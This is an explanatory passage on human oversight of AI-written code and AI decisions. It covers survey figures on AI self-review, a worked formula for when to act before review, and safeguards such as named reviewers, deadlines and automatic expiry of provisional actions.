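In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written, but 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. The sponsor sells AI review and benefits if managers think human review can't keep up, so the survey's claim that review is the main bottleneck deserves more caution than its simpler factual findings. Self-review is still risky because an agent that misunderstood a request when writing code may well misunderstand it again when reviewing that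 code. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner that AI could help with review, but that the agent that wrote the code shouldn't give it final approval.

An AI reviewer is safer if it runs on a model from a different company than the first agent's, gets the original request instead of that agent's summary, and is told exactly what to cross-check. In the survey, 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Those checks remove false alarms but can't reveal errors the tool missed, so reviewers also need to read some of the outputs it passed.

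False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If an AI reviewer wrongly flags a fifth of the 180 minor outputs and each flag takes three minutes to dismiss, the team spends 108 of its 600 minutes on false alarms.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

When waiting does harm and a mistake is easy to undo, an organisation can act on an unreviewed output and review it straight afterwards. Let *q* be the error rate, *T* the length of the review in minutes and *d* the harm done by each minute of waiting. A faulty action does harm *h* a minute until somebody reverses it, and lasting harm *L* that nobody can reverse. If the review would miss the same errors either way, acting first is better when

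q(hT + L) < dT

Suppose the error rate is 10%, a review takes 12 minutes, and waiting does 3 units of harm a minute. Reviewing first then does 36 units of harm every time. If a faulty action does 10 units of harm a minute until the review ends and can then be fully undone, acting first does 12 units on average. The two plans do equal harm on average if each faulty action also does 240 units of lasting harm. If each faulty action instead wiped out records whose loss counts as 2,000 units, acting first would do 212 units of harm on average.

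CodeRabbit uses a version of this with its own engineers. Gill told Kerner that most low-risk changes go out without a human review, and that the company counts the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to submit their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This is the company's own account, and Gill gave no defect rates. The method also depends on counting escaped errors, and only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisation counted them.

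A smaller first step often keeps *L* low. The hospitals in the outbreak example could cancel the first two days of operations and decide about the rest once someone has checked the forecast. A bank could hold a suspicious payment for an hour instead of closing the account.

The later review can easily slip because nobody is waiting for it once the decision has gone ahead. Each provisional action needs a named reviewer and a deadline for confirming or reversing it. The team should also limit how many provisional actions are open at once, because if one AI system makes the same mistake in 200 cases, all 200 will need reversing together.

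Acting before review is unsafe when the harm is permanent, as with a missile strike, or when it spreads faster than anyone can stop it. It is also unsafe when errors go unnoticed at first, because a wrong figure may have been copied into other reports by the time someone checks it. Some actions only look reversible. A benefits office can restore a payment it stopped by mistake, but the person may already have lost their home.

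Automatic expiry can protect people from forgotten provisional decisions, provided the earlier state was safe. A wrongly frozen account should reopen if nobody confirms the freeze, but a firewall shouldn't readmit a suspected attacker just because nobody confirmed the block.
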